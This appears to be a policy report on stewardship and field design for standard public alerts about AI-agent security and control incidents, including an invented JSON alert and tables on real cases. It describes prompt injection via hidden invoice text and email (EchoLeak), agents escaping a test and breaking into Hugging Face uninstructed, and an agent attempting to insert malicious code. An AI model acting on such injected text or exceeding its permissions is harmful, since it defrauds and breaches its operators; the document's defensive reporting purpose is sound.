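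A safe harbour could protect a careless company from the people it harmed, depending on how much it covers. CIRCIA offers a model that American companies already know. Once it is in force, nobody will be able to sue a company for submitting a report or use the report as evidence. The underlying logs are not protected, so a victim could still use them to prove its case. A similar rule for AI incidents would let an engineer write frankly to an authority without taking away the victim's claim. It would do less for public alerts, since anyone can read those and use them to decide what to ask for in court.

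The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, the 2015 law behind CISA's indicator-sharing service, is the main existing protection. It also protects companies that share threat data directly with each other if they follow its rules, such as removing unrelated personal information. If an AI company followed those rules when warning its competitors how its agent broke into a customer's network, the customer could not sue over the warning but could still sue over the break-in.

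The law also predates AI agents. It covers information such as attackers' methods, software flaws and ways of defeating security controls. It would probably cover part of an account of how an agent escaped from a test. It less clearly covers the agent's instructions and recorded reasoning, so a cautious company might leave them out, although other developers would find them among the most useful parts.

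Even this limited protection may not last. The law has lapsed a handful of times in the past two years and survived on short extensions (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The latest extension, in a September funding bill, moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

The main obstacle to renewing the cybersecurity information-sharing law has been Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026) reports that three dozen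 business groups want a ten-year renewal and cite AI threats as a reason for urgency.

On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again. Matishak reports that senators were also discussing a larger year-end package. Democrats will take over the Senate committee next year, which may make a long renewal easier. Until then, a company thinking of building an automatic feed of agent alerts can't be sure the legal protection will last as long as the project.

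## Who could set the standard: consortia, national bodies and owners of existing formats

The laws and guidance of 2026 mostly cover reports to governments and don't appoint anyone to maintain a common format for public alerts about agents. AI companies could write one through an industry consortium, or a standards body such as NIST or FIRST could. The organisations that maintain CVE, CSAF and STIX could also extend those formats, so that no new standard would be needed. By December 2026 none of these options had produced a format in general use, though several of the organisations involved had done work that a future maintainer could build on.

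### The case for an industry consortium

AI companies hold much of the evidence an alert needs, including model versions and attackers' instructions. A consortium could agree on how to record this evidence without waiting for a legislature, and could change the rules as researchers learn more.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues' first choice is the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 to look after open standards and tools for building agents, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP). DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its top-tier members. Huawei, Hitachi and Lenovo had joined by February 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). By May it had 190 members, including the US Army, the government of New South Wales and the American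 group Consumer Reports, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

This breadth would help because attackers also use non-American models, as the use of DeepSeek with ARTEX showed. A body with Chinese members such as Huawei may find it easier to approach other Chinese developers, though Huawei's membership doesn't commit DeepSeek to anything.

The foundation's work on MCP is another advantage. Many agents call their tools through this protocol, so the foundation could define a standard record of a tool call and use the same field names in alerts. An investigator could then copy the relevant calls from an agent's log without converting them. But the Linux Foundation's May announcement covers protocols and tools for building agents and doesn't mention incident alerts.

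The Frontier Model Forum has more experience of confidential sharing. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it is an industry-supported non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement covering three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as weaknesses in advanced models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking.

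Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve detection or test a model. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. A new consortium would have to repeat that work before rivals could safely exchange details of their products.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the Forum wrote that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much members share or how quickly.

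The agreement would be a narrow basis for public alerts. It defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to advanced models or manipulate them. If a criminal used an agent to attack a hospital, members could clearly share how he got past the model's safeguards, but it is less clear that they could share the network addresses he attacked from. The hospital would receive nothing, because the six companies share only with each other. In May the Frontier Model Forum said it was working to include other developers and exploring sharing with governments, but its plans did not include a public alert format.

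The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has come closer to the subject. It began in July 2024 as a project of OASIS, which maintains STIX and CSAF. OASIS's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) invites researchers, technical contributors and organisations to take part, and asks companies for sponsorship.

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises security teams on what to preserve after an incident, including system prompts, user prompts, raw outputs and logs of calls to outside tools. CoSAI recommends using STIX 2.1 to share the results and making submissions to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. It also recommends that teams remove personal data and link the indicators and techniques to the attack before sharing. These steps are useful preparation for an alert, but CoSAI's advice on sharing doesn't list the fields an alert should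 have. The framework's summary of incident types includes attacks that use AI, but has no separate entry for an agent that exceeds its limits when no attacker is involved.

CoSAI (2026) has since published guidance on MCP security, agent identity and the division of responsibility between companies. Its published and forthcoming work does not include an alert format. Its group on telemetry, the records software produces about its own activity, would be a sensible place to start one.

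The Open Secure AI Alliance's SAFE draft goes further on reporting duties but does not specify data fields. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, which is also the parent of the Agentic AI Foundation. This could make it easier to bring SAFE to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which belong to the Agentic AI Foundation but had not joined the alliance as of August.

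### The case for a standards body

A standards body doesn't have to publish embarrassing facts about its own models, so it has less reason to keep such facts out of the format. It can also give more weight to the needs of the people who read alerts.

Many companies already use NIST's guidance in their security programmes. In their October practices for control incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA link much of their advice to numbered items in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A company that already checks itself against that framework can add the new advice to its existing list, and it could add an alert standard the same way.

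NIST's pace has been uneven. It and the other agencies published the October practices less than three months after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but NIST's report on the May workshop took almost six months, and NIST still listed incident information sharing as future work. Agencies can issue voluntary advice faster than they can get hundreds of organisations to agree on data fields.

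FIRST may be a better fit for alerts. Its members are incident-response teams, which both write and receive alerts, and it already maintains the Traffic Light Protocol and CVSS. CoSAI also points to FIRST for standards on sharing indicators and techniques. Its main weakness is its lack of special access to AI companies' records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest FIRST as a later steward but don't report that it has sought the role.

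The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works through national standards bodies, which gives its standards unusually wide reach. But it is a poor place to write a first draft, because adoption can be slow even when the text is finished. ISO and its partner IEC took more than two years to adopt CSAF 2.0 after OASIS had approved it. ISO/IEC 25870 was the only ISO document on NIST's list of existing resources for AI incident work.

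The European Commission can ask ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, to write standards that companies use to show they comply with EU law. An ETSI standard could, for example, specify the machine-readable format that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves unnamed. Neither ISO nor ETSI has an agent-alert format in general use, and both would probably do more good by adopting a tested format than by writing a new one.

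Open technical bodies can also receive proposals faster than they agree on them. Vectra AI's *AI agent security* counts 165 active drafts on agent identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. No working group had adopted any of them. The number is high partly because anyone can submit a draft, but companies still have no agreed standard to follow.

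### The case for extending what exists

Defenders' software can already read CVE records, CSAF advisories and STIX objects. If the owners of these formats added what alerts about AI agents require, a hospital would not have to buy a new tool or subscribe to another feed. An AI company could start now by publishing a STIX extension or describing an incident in CSAF's incident-response profile.

An existing resource can adapt quickly, as MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has done. Vectra AI counts 29 agent-specific entries in the July 2026 release, which added three sub-techniques for poisoning a tool by altering its definition, its code or the response it returns. But adding a technique to a catalogue is easier than adding a field to a format, because existing software only has to accept another technique number.

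The owners of existing formats have already done some relevant work, such as the CVE Program's draft AI playbook and its pilot with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the STIX committee's draft policy on extensions. But these efforts deal with separate parts of an alert. A company could publish a valid CVE record, CSAF advisory and STIX file about the same attack, and a program might still fail to match them unless the formats' owners agree on how to name a model and its version.

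### The same tests for all three

The table compares the routes by what a steward would need.

| Test | Industry consortium | Standards body | Owners of CVE, CSAF and STIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a first version | Days to over a year: SAFE's draft came 8 days after its alliance launched, CoSAI's framework 15 months after CoSAI did | Months for NIST guidance; probably years for an international standard | Days for an unofficial STIX extension; STIX 2.1 took almost two years from public review to approval |
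| Who may join | Many kinds of organisation at the Agentic AI Foundation; leading developers at the Forum; any technical contributor at CoSAI | The public can comment on NIST drafts; response teams join FIRST, national bodies join ISO, and organisations join ETSI | Approved authorities and working groups at CVE; OASIS members for CSAF and STIX |
| Who pays | Members and sponsors | The US government for NIST; mainly members for the others, plus sales of standards at ISO | The US government for CVE; mainly members for OASIS |
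| Reach outside the United States | Wide at the Agentic AI Foundation; no foreign members at the Forum | Widest at ISO; strong in Europe at ETSI | Already international |
| Ability to revise quickly | Good, if members agree | Fair for NIST guidance; poor at ISO | Good for extensions; poor for the core formats |
| Access to AI companies' data | Best, because members hold it | Depends on cooperation | Some, through companies that publish CVE records |
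| Power to secure compliance | Membership terms and pressure from other members | Little directly, unless laws or contracts adopt the standard | CVE can enforce rules on its authorities; nobody has to use a STIX extension |

A consortium is the best option for speed and data, while existing formats have wider reach because defenders already use them. All three routes are weak on compliance. A government could help by requiring the format in its contracts to buy agents, which would affect large suppliers without a new reporting law.

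### How earlier formats changed hands

A small group wrote the first version of each major format, and usually another organisation took over later.

| Format | Who began it | Who took over | Time to the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | MITRE, with US government sponsorship, in 1999 | Nobody; MITRE still maintains it | No handover in 27 years |
| CVSS | A US presidential advisory council, in 2005 | FIRST | Less than a year |
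| CSAF | ICASI, an industry consortium, which published its predecessor in 2011 | OASIS, in 2016 | Five years, and 14 to adoption by ISO and IEC |
| STIX | MITRE, with US government sponsorship, by 2012 | OASIS, in 2015 | About three years |

Three of the four formats moved to a new organisation within five years, which gives some support to Mittelsteadt and colleagues' plan for a consortium to draft the standard and a more widely trusted body to formalise it later. But only CSAF began with an industry consortium, and the organisations that took over were FIRST and OASIS, neither of which is a national body. Based on that record, FIRST is more likely than NIST to take over the standard.

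Four cases are not many, and all of them succeeded. A format that companies drafted and then abandoned would not appear in the table. CVE also shows that a format can spread without moving to a new owner, since MITRE kept its central role while hundreds of other organisations began publishing records.

The history of CSAF is also encouraging because its first drafters were writing a format for admitting flaws in their own products. They had a practical reason to do it well, because customers needed the information to install repairs. But an AI company has less to gain from describing an agent that escaped from a test, particularly if customers don't have to do anything.

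### Rules written by those who must follow them

A consortium might therefore write rules that require little of its members. The Frontier Model Forum argues that governments should define reportable incidents narrowly and generally leave near misses to voluntary channels. It says broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials could miss the serious ones. That concern is reasonable, but narrow definitions would also spare the Forum's members some work and embarrassment.

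The Forum was discussing mandatory reports to authorities. An alert format can cover more, since it could include a category for near misses without obliging anyone to publish them. If a consortium left that category out, voluntary reports would be harder to compare, and the omission would be a stronger sign that the consortium was protecting its members.

Consortia can also bring in outsiders. Anyone can read CoSAI's drafts in its public repositories. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), the AI Alliance and the Cloud Security Alliance joined its technical steering committee in its second year. For an alert standard, the hospitals and response teams that would use it should be able to vote as well as comment. Otherwise, AI companies could disregard their comments and leave out fields the companies dislike.

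Leaving out important companies is a more immediate problem for some consortia than for others. The Forum's membership rule excludes many smaller cloud providers, but its present members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all run large cloud services. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the rule excludes cloud platforms, whose records may be essential for finding malicious agents. The Agentic AI Foundation has a much broader membership. An industry group that handles sensitive information can also have international members. The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, for example, has members from more than 70 countries.

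### Money and trust at a public body

A national body can lose its budget, its staff or the confidence of foreign users. The CVE Program nearly closed in 2025, which showed how much the world can depend on one government contract. Political priorities can also change who does the work. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project, even though CISA sponsors CVE and publishes alerts about agents.

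NIST has also changed its terminology, from "AI incidents" in its slides for the May workshop to "SI" (super intelligence) incidents in its November report on the same workshop. If a format's field names changed in the same way, software that searches for the old name would miss records that use the new one. Companies abroad might also hesitate to rename their fields just because one government had adopted a different term.

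If a well-written standard is public and its licence allows copying, other organisations can keep using it, and perhaps continue the work, when its steward runs into trouble. Maintaining definitions also costs much less than running an exchange that collects and analyses reports. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that a trusted middle power or several governments could fund their proposed exchange as an alternative to American funding, and the same funders could pay a few editors to maintain a standard.

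Private funding has its own risks, since sponsors can leave and a steward that charges for access may exclude the small organisations that most need help. The Global Signal Exchange for online fraud charges most members but gives some, such as national police forces, free access. An alert standard should be free for everyone to read and use.

### A place for control incidents

Extending existing formats could leave control incidents poorly covered, because CVE mostly excludes them, and CSAF and STIX can describe them only in free text.

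October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA suggests a way around part of this problem. In the guidance, an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can involve both, as in July, when OpenAI had a control incident and its agents caused a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A STIX extension could represent these as two linked incidents, so neither company would have to fit its account into the other's category.

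That would give control incidents a place in the file, but someone would still have to maintain the definition. The STIX committee could refer to the agencies' wording, but it would have to decide what to do whenever the agencies changed it. An organisation responsible only for alerts about agents could settle such questions more easily than three organisations with other responsibilities.

### Combining the routes

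These candidates could share the work. CoSAI is well placed to draft the fields because it already has an incident framework and is part of the organisation that publishes STIX and CSAF. It could publish the fields as a STIX extension and a CSAF profile, with test cases from members of the Agentic AI Foundation. FIRST could later take charge of the definitions, while NIST helped turn them into guidance and ETSI helped turn them into European standards.

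This plan depends on AI companies agreeing to use the draft, which CoSAI cannot compel. As a condition of joining, they should also agree to a handover date, perhaps three years after the first version. That would give them time to correct early mistakes while limiting how long they decide what the public can learn about their own agents.

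## What a common alert would have to contain

Most of the fields for a common alert already exist in other formats and frameworks. CSAF has identifiers, product lists, remedies and revision histories. STIX has indicators and confidence scores, and ATT&CK and ATLAS assign ID numbers to techniques. A new format would mainly have to add a description of the agent, covering its model and harness, its permissions, and whether anyone told it to do what it did.

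Researchers have proposed templates that supply some of these additions, though for different readers. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew up 29 criteria for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. They started with 88 candidates from four resources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how AI was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the system's name and version are optional. Having so few mandatory criteria lets almost anyone file a report, which suits a policymaker who follows harm across many countries. But a security officer who received only the mandatory answers couldn't tell whether her company used the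 same agent.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, considered what an investigator needs to explain why an agent went wrong. They want reports to give the exact version of the model and system, the tools the agent had, and what each tool let it do. These details are much closer to what a defender needs. They also want developers to keep full activity logs for investigators, though such logs are usually too private for a public alert. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for a standard report for outside researchers to use when they find flaws in AI systems.

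### Twelve fields

| Field | What the author enters | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier, dates and links | A number for the alert, a number for the incident, the main dates and any related notices | CSAF and STIX; a shared incident number is new |
| 2. Kind of event | The agent's role and how far the event went | New |
| 3. Model | Name, exact version, settings, and how the author knows | New; optional for Perset and colleagues |
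| 4. Harness, tools and permissions | The software around the model, what it could do, and which permissions the event depended on | New; partly from Ezell and colleagues |
| 5. Direction | Who or what directed the action, and how much the agent did alone | New |
| 6. Techniques | ATT&CK or ATLAS numbers | Existing |
| 7. Indicators | Addresses, file hashes, hidden instructions, sequences of tool calls | STIX; the last two types are new |
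| 8. Evidence and confidence | The records the author saw, who holds the rest, and how sure the author is of each claim | Confidence from STIX; the rest is new |
| 9. Affected parties | Products and versions, organisations and their roles, period of exposure | CSAF for products; the rest is new |
| 10. Severity | A score for the flaw, test results and the actual harm | CVSS and the OECD scale; test results are new |
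| 11. Remedy | What to install, change or check, and who has to do it | CSAF |
| 12. Revision history | What changed and when, and which version of the definitions applies | CSAF; the version of the definitions is new |

Every field needs an answer, but "unknown", "withheld" and "does not apply" should all count as answers, because a blank could mean any of the three. An author who withholds something should give a reason and, if the reason is temporary, a date for reviewing the decision. A company could still write "withheld" in half the fields, but its customers would see which fields it had withheld.

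### Identifying the event

Each alert needs its own number, and each incident needs a number that every publisher can cite. The first publisher to report an incident could create its number. If a victim and an AI company each create one before learning of the other's, either can revise its alert to link the two.

An alert should give separate dates for when the activity began, when someone detected it, when it stopped and when a fix became available. Its author should mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's reporting template includes an "end date" without defining it. That date could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

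To describe the kind of event, an alert would have to state the agent's role and how far the event progressed. An attacker may have used the agent or subverted it, or the agent may have acted uninstructed, and more than one of these may apply. EchoLeak was a flaw with no reported attack, while an agent that nearly reached the internet is a near miss. The format should also have a value for attempts, such as the case GovAI mentions of an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, because the project's users would want to know whether it succeeded.

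Alert writers also need a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether one faulty agent release that deletes files at 40 companies is one incident or many. For a public alert, it would be more useful to count this as one alert with 40 occurrences, since all the companies need the same fix.

### Describing the agent

The model's name and version let other people connect incidents that involve the same system. The alert should also say how its author identified the model. The provider can check its records, but a victim usually has to guess, as Hugging Face did in July. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research that used specially written questions to identify a model's version with high accuracy in controlled settings. Nobody has yet shown this working on an attacker's agent, whose replies may be short and mixed with commands.

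The model version alone is often not enough to reproduce an event. Ezell and colleagues also want reports to include settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's output. The system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave, matters too. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Nobody could have detected that change from the model's version number alone. The alert should give the version or date of the system prompt even when the company keeps the text secret.

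An alert should distinguish the tools that the event depended on from the other tools the agent could use. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that had remote access to a user's computer, made unintended changes, and left the machine unusable. The agent may also have been able to browse the web, but an owner who wants to avoid the same accident needs to know about the remote access.

### Describing the action

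The direction field records who directed the action: the operator, an outside attacker, nobody, or someone unknown. If nobody directed it, the alert's author should give the agent's original instructions and the limits in force. Quotations from the agent's recorded reasoning can help as evidence, but Ezell and colleagues caution that this text does not always match the process that produced the action, so it may not explain the action.

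An alert can take technique numbers directly from ATT&CK and ATLAS, and should record the attacker's goal in a separate entry. Chang and colleagues file each technique in Cisco's framework under one objective, but acknowledge that a technique often serves several. An attacker might use the same hidden instruction to steal money from one company and documents from another. The list of techniques also needs room for those that have no number yet. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list based on the AI methods of a decade ago.

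### What the author knows, and how

Each important claim in an alert needs its own confidence score. An AI company may be certain that its model wrote a piece of malware but only fairly sure who asked for it, and a single score for the whole alert would hide that difference.

The evidence field should list who holds the remaining records and how long they will keep them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. A victim who reads an alert six weeks after an attack may therefore request logs that no longer exist.

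It also helps to include how the event was detected. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a bookkeeper found a fraud that every monitoring tool had missed, other companies should not rely on the same tools to catch similar fraud.

The remedy field should name who can act, because different people can fix different causes. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and contextual factors come from its task, tools and surroundings. Cognitive errors are observable failures in how the agent handled a task, such as treating a stranger's text as an order. The term does not imply a human-like mind. When a web page hijacks an agent, for example, the developer can improve the filter on incoming text and the owner can block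 the page.

### How much the agent did alone

The share of an operation that an agent carried out depends on what the author counts. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each a single tool call, while the people running it make 20 decisions, such as choosing a target or approving the use of a stolen password. The agent works for 6 hours and the people for 14. Investigators later find 50 points where the operation could have gone another way. The agent made the choice at 30 of them and people at 20.

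| Measure | Agent | People | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, set against human decisions | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| Decisions | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Hours | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| Hours, including 100 spent building the harness | 6 | 114 | 5% |

An honest author could publish any of these figures. Each measure is also ambiguous. A tool call that scans 500 addresses might count as one action or as 500. If ten copies of the agent ran side by side for those 6 hours, they did 60 hours of work, and the agent's share of the hours rises from 30% to 81%. Policymakers want to know whether the attackers still needed skilled people, and counting decisions comes closest to measuring that, but two investigators would probably disagree about which decisions mattered.

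The alert should give the counts, name the measure and say whether preparation is included. Some authors will have only some of this information. An AI company can count the messages people sent to its model but not the hours they spent planning elsewhere, and a victim can count neither.

A rough scale would be better for those authors than an invented percentage. Perset and colleagues offer one with four levels, from lowest to highest autonomy: the AI only supports a person, or a person is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop". Their form records the maximum level, which would overstate the agent's autonomy in an operation where it worked alone for ten minutes in a week. An alert should also give the usual level.

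### Severity when an attack works only sometimes

Take the accounts agent from the invented example that pays a fake invoice because of hidden text. Suppose its maker sends the same invoice to a test copy 100 times and the agent pays 12 times. A single attempt fails 88% of the time. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.88^20 ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

An attack that usually fails is therefore still a serious risk if the attacker can easily repeat it. But after 100 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%, so the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts could be anywhere from 77% to 99%. These figures also assume that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If the agent paid only when an employee had phrased a request in a certain way, resending the email to a company where nobody writes like that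 would achieve little.

Twenty failed attacks after a fix are weak evidence that the fix worked, because the unrepaired agent would also resist all twenty about 8% of the time. After 300 failures in a row, the maker could say with 95% confidence that the attack in this invoice now succeeds less than 1% of the time, but it still wouldn't know how the agent handles an invoice with different wording. An alert should give the number of trials and successful attacks before and after the fix, along with what the maker varied.

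Neither CVSS 3.1 nor CVSS 4.0 has a field for these numbers. Version 4.0 does replace the single scope rating with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems, so a scorer could show that a hijacked assistant exposed data in another system.

OWASP has designed its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to take account of the agent around the flaw. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026. It begins with a CVSS 4.0 score, B, and adds part of the gap between that score and 10:

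AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the invoice flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7. The agent pays without approval, takes instructions in ordinary language and behaves unpredictably, so it scores 1 on three factors. It scores 0.5 on five others and 0 on the last two, so F is 5.5. Attackers are using the flaw and there are no safeguards, so T and M are 1. The result is 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.55 = 9.4, which moves the flaw from "high" to "critical".

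The calculation has drawbacks for a public alert. One of its ten factors covers how unpredictable the agent is, rather than how often an attack succeeds. If the invoice trick worked 95 times in 100, the agent would arguably be more predictable, which would slightly lower the score.

The score also depends heavily on how an assessor rates the safeguards. Requiring a person to approve every payment would stop most of these thefts, but if the assessor changes only the autonomy factor, from 1 to 0, the score falls from 9.4 to 9.3. If she also counts the approvals as a strong safeguard, a multiplier of 0.67 lowers the score to 6.2, or "medium". That is well below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor. OWASP says the multiplier is provisional and that it will adjust it as organisations report their experience.

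AIVSS is more useful as a guide to repairs. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that scores 2.1 in CVSS and 7.1 in AIVSS. Most of that risk comes from the agent's freedom, so OWASP advises the owner to restrict the agent instead of relying on a patch. An alert's author could publish the ten factors for the product's default settings and let each owner change those that differ. The CVSS score and the trial results should come first, since neither depends on the customer's safeguards. AIVSS does not accept CVSS 3.1 scores, such as EchoLeak's 9.3, so these need to be recalculated first.

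Neither system suits a control incident that involves no flaw in a product. An alert's author could rate the harm on the OECD's scale, whose levels are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. An event can need both a severity score for the flaw and a rating for the harm, because a critical flaw may have harmed nobody. An agent may also delete a hospital's records without having any flaw that CVSS can score.

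### An invented alert in full

The record below fills all twelve fields for the invoice attack. The companies, products and events are invented.

```json
{
  "format_version": "1.0",
  "alert_id": "EXAMPLE-2027-014",
  "incident_id": "EXAMPLE-INC-2027-009",
  "related_notices": "none yet; CVE identifier requested",
  "dates": {
    "first_activity": "2027-02-02 (estimated)",
    "detected": "2027-02-09 (known)",
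    "stopped": "unknown",
    "fix_available": "2027-02-12 (known)" },
  "event": {
    "role": ["attacker subverted agent"],
    "stage": "incident" },
  "model": {
    "name": "Example Model", "version": "4.1.3",
    "temperature": 0.7, "basis": "provider's records" },
  "harness": {
    "name": "Example Ledger Agent",
    "system_prompt_date": "2026-11-20",
    "tools": ["read_email", "read_pdf", "pay_supplier"],
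    "permissions_needed": ["read mail from strangers",
                           "pay without approval"] },
  "direction": {
    "directed_by": "outside attacker",
    "means": "white text hidden in a PDF invoice",
    "attacker_automation": "unknown" },
  "techniques": ["ATLAS AML.T0051.001"],
  "indicators": [
    { "type": "sender domain", "value": "billing.example" },
    { "type": "hidden text", "value": "withheld",
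      "reason": "many customers still need the fix",
      "review": "2027-03-15" } ],
  "evidence": {
    "seen": ["both victims' tool-call logs", "the invoice",
             "400 tests"],
    "noticed_by": "a customer's bookkeeper",
    "confidence": { "cause": 95, "same_attacker": 60 },
    "logs_held_by": "maker", "logs_kept_until": "2027-08-09" },
  "affected": {
    "versions": "2.0 to 2.3", "exposed_since": "2026-11-20",
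    "victims": 2, "victim_names": "withheld (at their request)",
    "loss": "EUR 31,000" },
  "severity": {
    "cvss_4.0": 8.7, "harm": "incident",
    "before_fix": { "trials": 100, "successes": 12 },
    "after_fix": { "trials": 300, "successes": 0 } },
  "remedy": {
    "owner": ["install 2.4", "or require approval for payments",
              "check payments since 2026-11-20"] },
  "revisions": [
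    { "version": 1, "date": "2027-02-12", "change": "first issue" } ]
}
```

A reader who will never open that file needs the same facts in ordinary language:

> Criminals are emailing invoices with hidden instructions to companies that use Example Ledger Agent. The agent may follow the instructions and pay the criminals. Your company is at risk if it runs versions 2.0 to 2.3 and lets the agent pay suppliers without a person's approval. Install version 2.4. If you can't do that today, turn on approval for every payment. Two customers lost a total of €31,000 in February. Check all payments since 20 November 2026, starting with those for invoices from billing.example. The trick worked in 12 of 100 tests, so instructions that your agent ignored once could still work if the criminals send them again. The maker will decide on 15 March whether to publish the hidden text.

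An owner whose agent can only prepare payments for someone else to approve can stop reading after the third sentence, because the alert doesn't apply to her agent. Her software could check this automatically by comparing the "permissions_needed" entry with the agent's settings, if both use the same names for permissions. Those names are probably the hardest part of the record to standardise, because each product divides up its permissions differently.

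The two confidence scores apply to different claims. The maker is nearly certain that hidden text caused the payments, so customers should act. It is much less sure that one attacker was behind both thefts, so a police officer reading the alert shouldn't assume that.

### The fields tested on three real cases

The next table shows how far the public documents would fill the twelve fields for GTG-1002, EchoLeak and the Hugging Face intrusion.

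| Field | GTG-1002 | EchoLeak | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and links | A label for the group, but no shared incident number | CVE-2025-32711 | IR-2026-07, which OpenAI's main notices did not use |
| Kind of event | Attacker used an agent | Attacker could subvert an agent; no reported attack | Agents acted uninstructed; first reported as an attack |
| Model | **Empty:** product name only | **Empty:** product name only | Partly filled: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model |
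| Harness, tools and permissions | Partly filled, from the account of how the attackers ran Claude Code | Partly filled; the design of the safeguards is not public | Partly filled, from the companies' technical reports |
| Direction | The attackers; 80–90% automated, by an unstated measure | Text in an attacker's email | Nobody directed the break-in; OpenAI had set the test |
| Techniques | An analyst could take them from the narrative | Prompt injection, recorded as command injection | Security firms matched them to ATT&CK |
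| Indicators | **Empty:** Anthropic published none | **Empty:** no reported attack to leave any | **Empty:** Hugging Face redacted them |
| Evidence and confidence | High confidence in the attribution, without the evidence | A researchers' demonstration | Thousands of reconstructed actions and an outside review |
| Affected parties | About thirty organisations | Copilot customers, without a period of exposure | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services, not all named |
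| Severity | **No flaw score:** the attack was not a flaw in one product | 9.3 in CVSS 3.1, without a success rate | **Empty** in the July notices |
| Remedy | Anthropic banned the accounts | Microsoft repaired the service | Replace access tokens; install the repaired Artifactory |
| Revision history | Would begin in November 2025 | Would begin in June 2025 | Would need several updates between July and August 2026 |

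None of the three columns contains indicators, but the common format would show why. Anthropic and Hugging Face would have to enter "withheld", and Microsoft could enter "does not apply". A security officer would then know that it was worth asking Anthropic or Hugging Face for indicators, and that Microsoft had none to share.

Microsoft, like Anthropic, could have filled in the model version. For EchoLeak, the missing details affect how far a customer can trust the repair. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden text as a stranger's command, or had recognised it and followed it anyway. They say investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and a record of what Microsoft changed. In an alert, Microsoft could state which of these records it had kept and whether anyone outside the company had examined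 them, without publishing the records themselves.

The "affected parties" field also has to let an author list an organisation once for each of its roles, because OpenAI had more than one role in the Hugging Face case.

### One format with three profiles, or three formats

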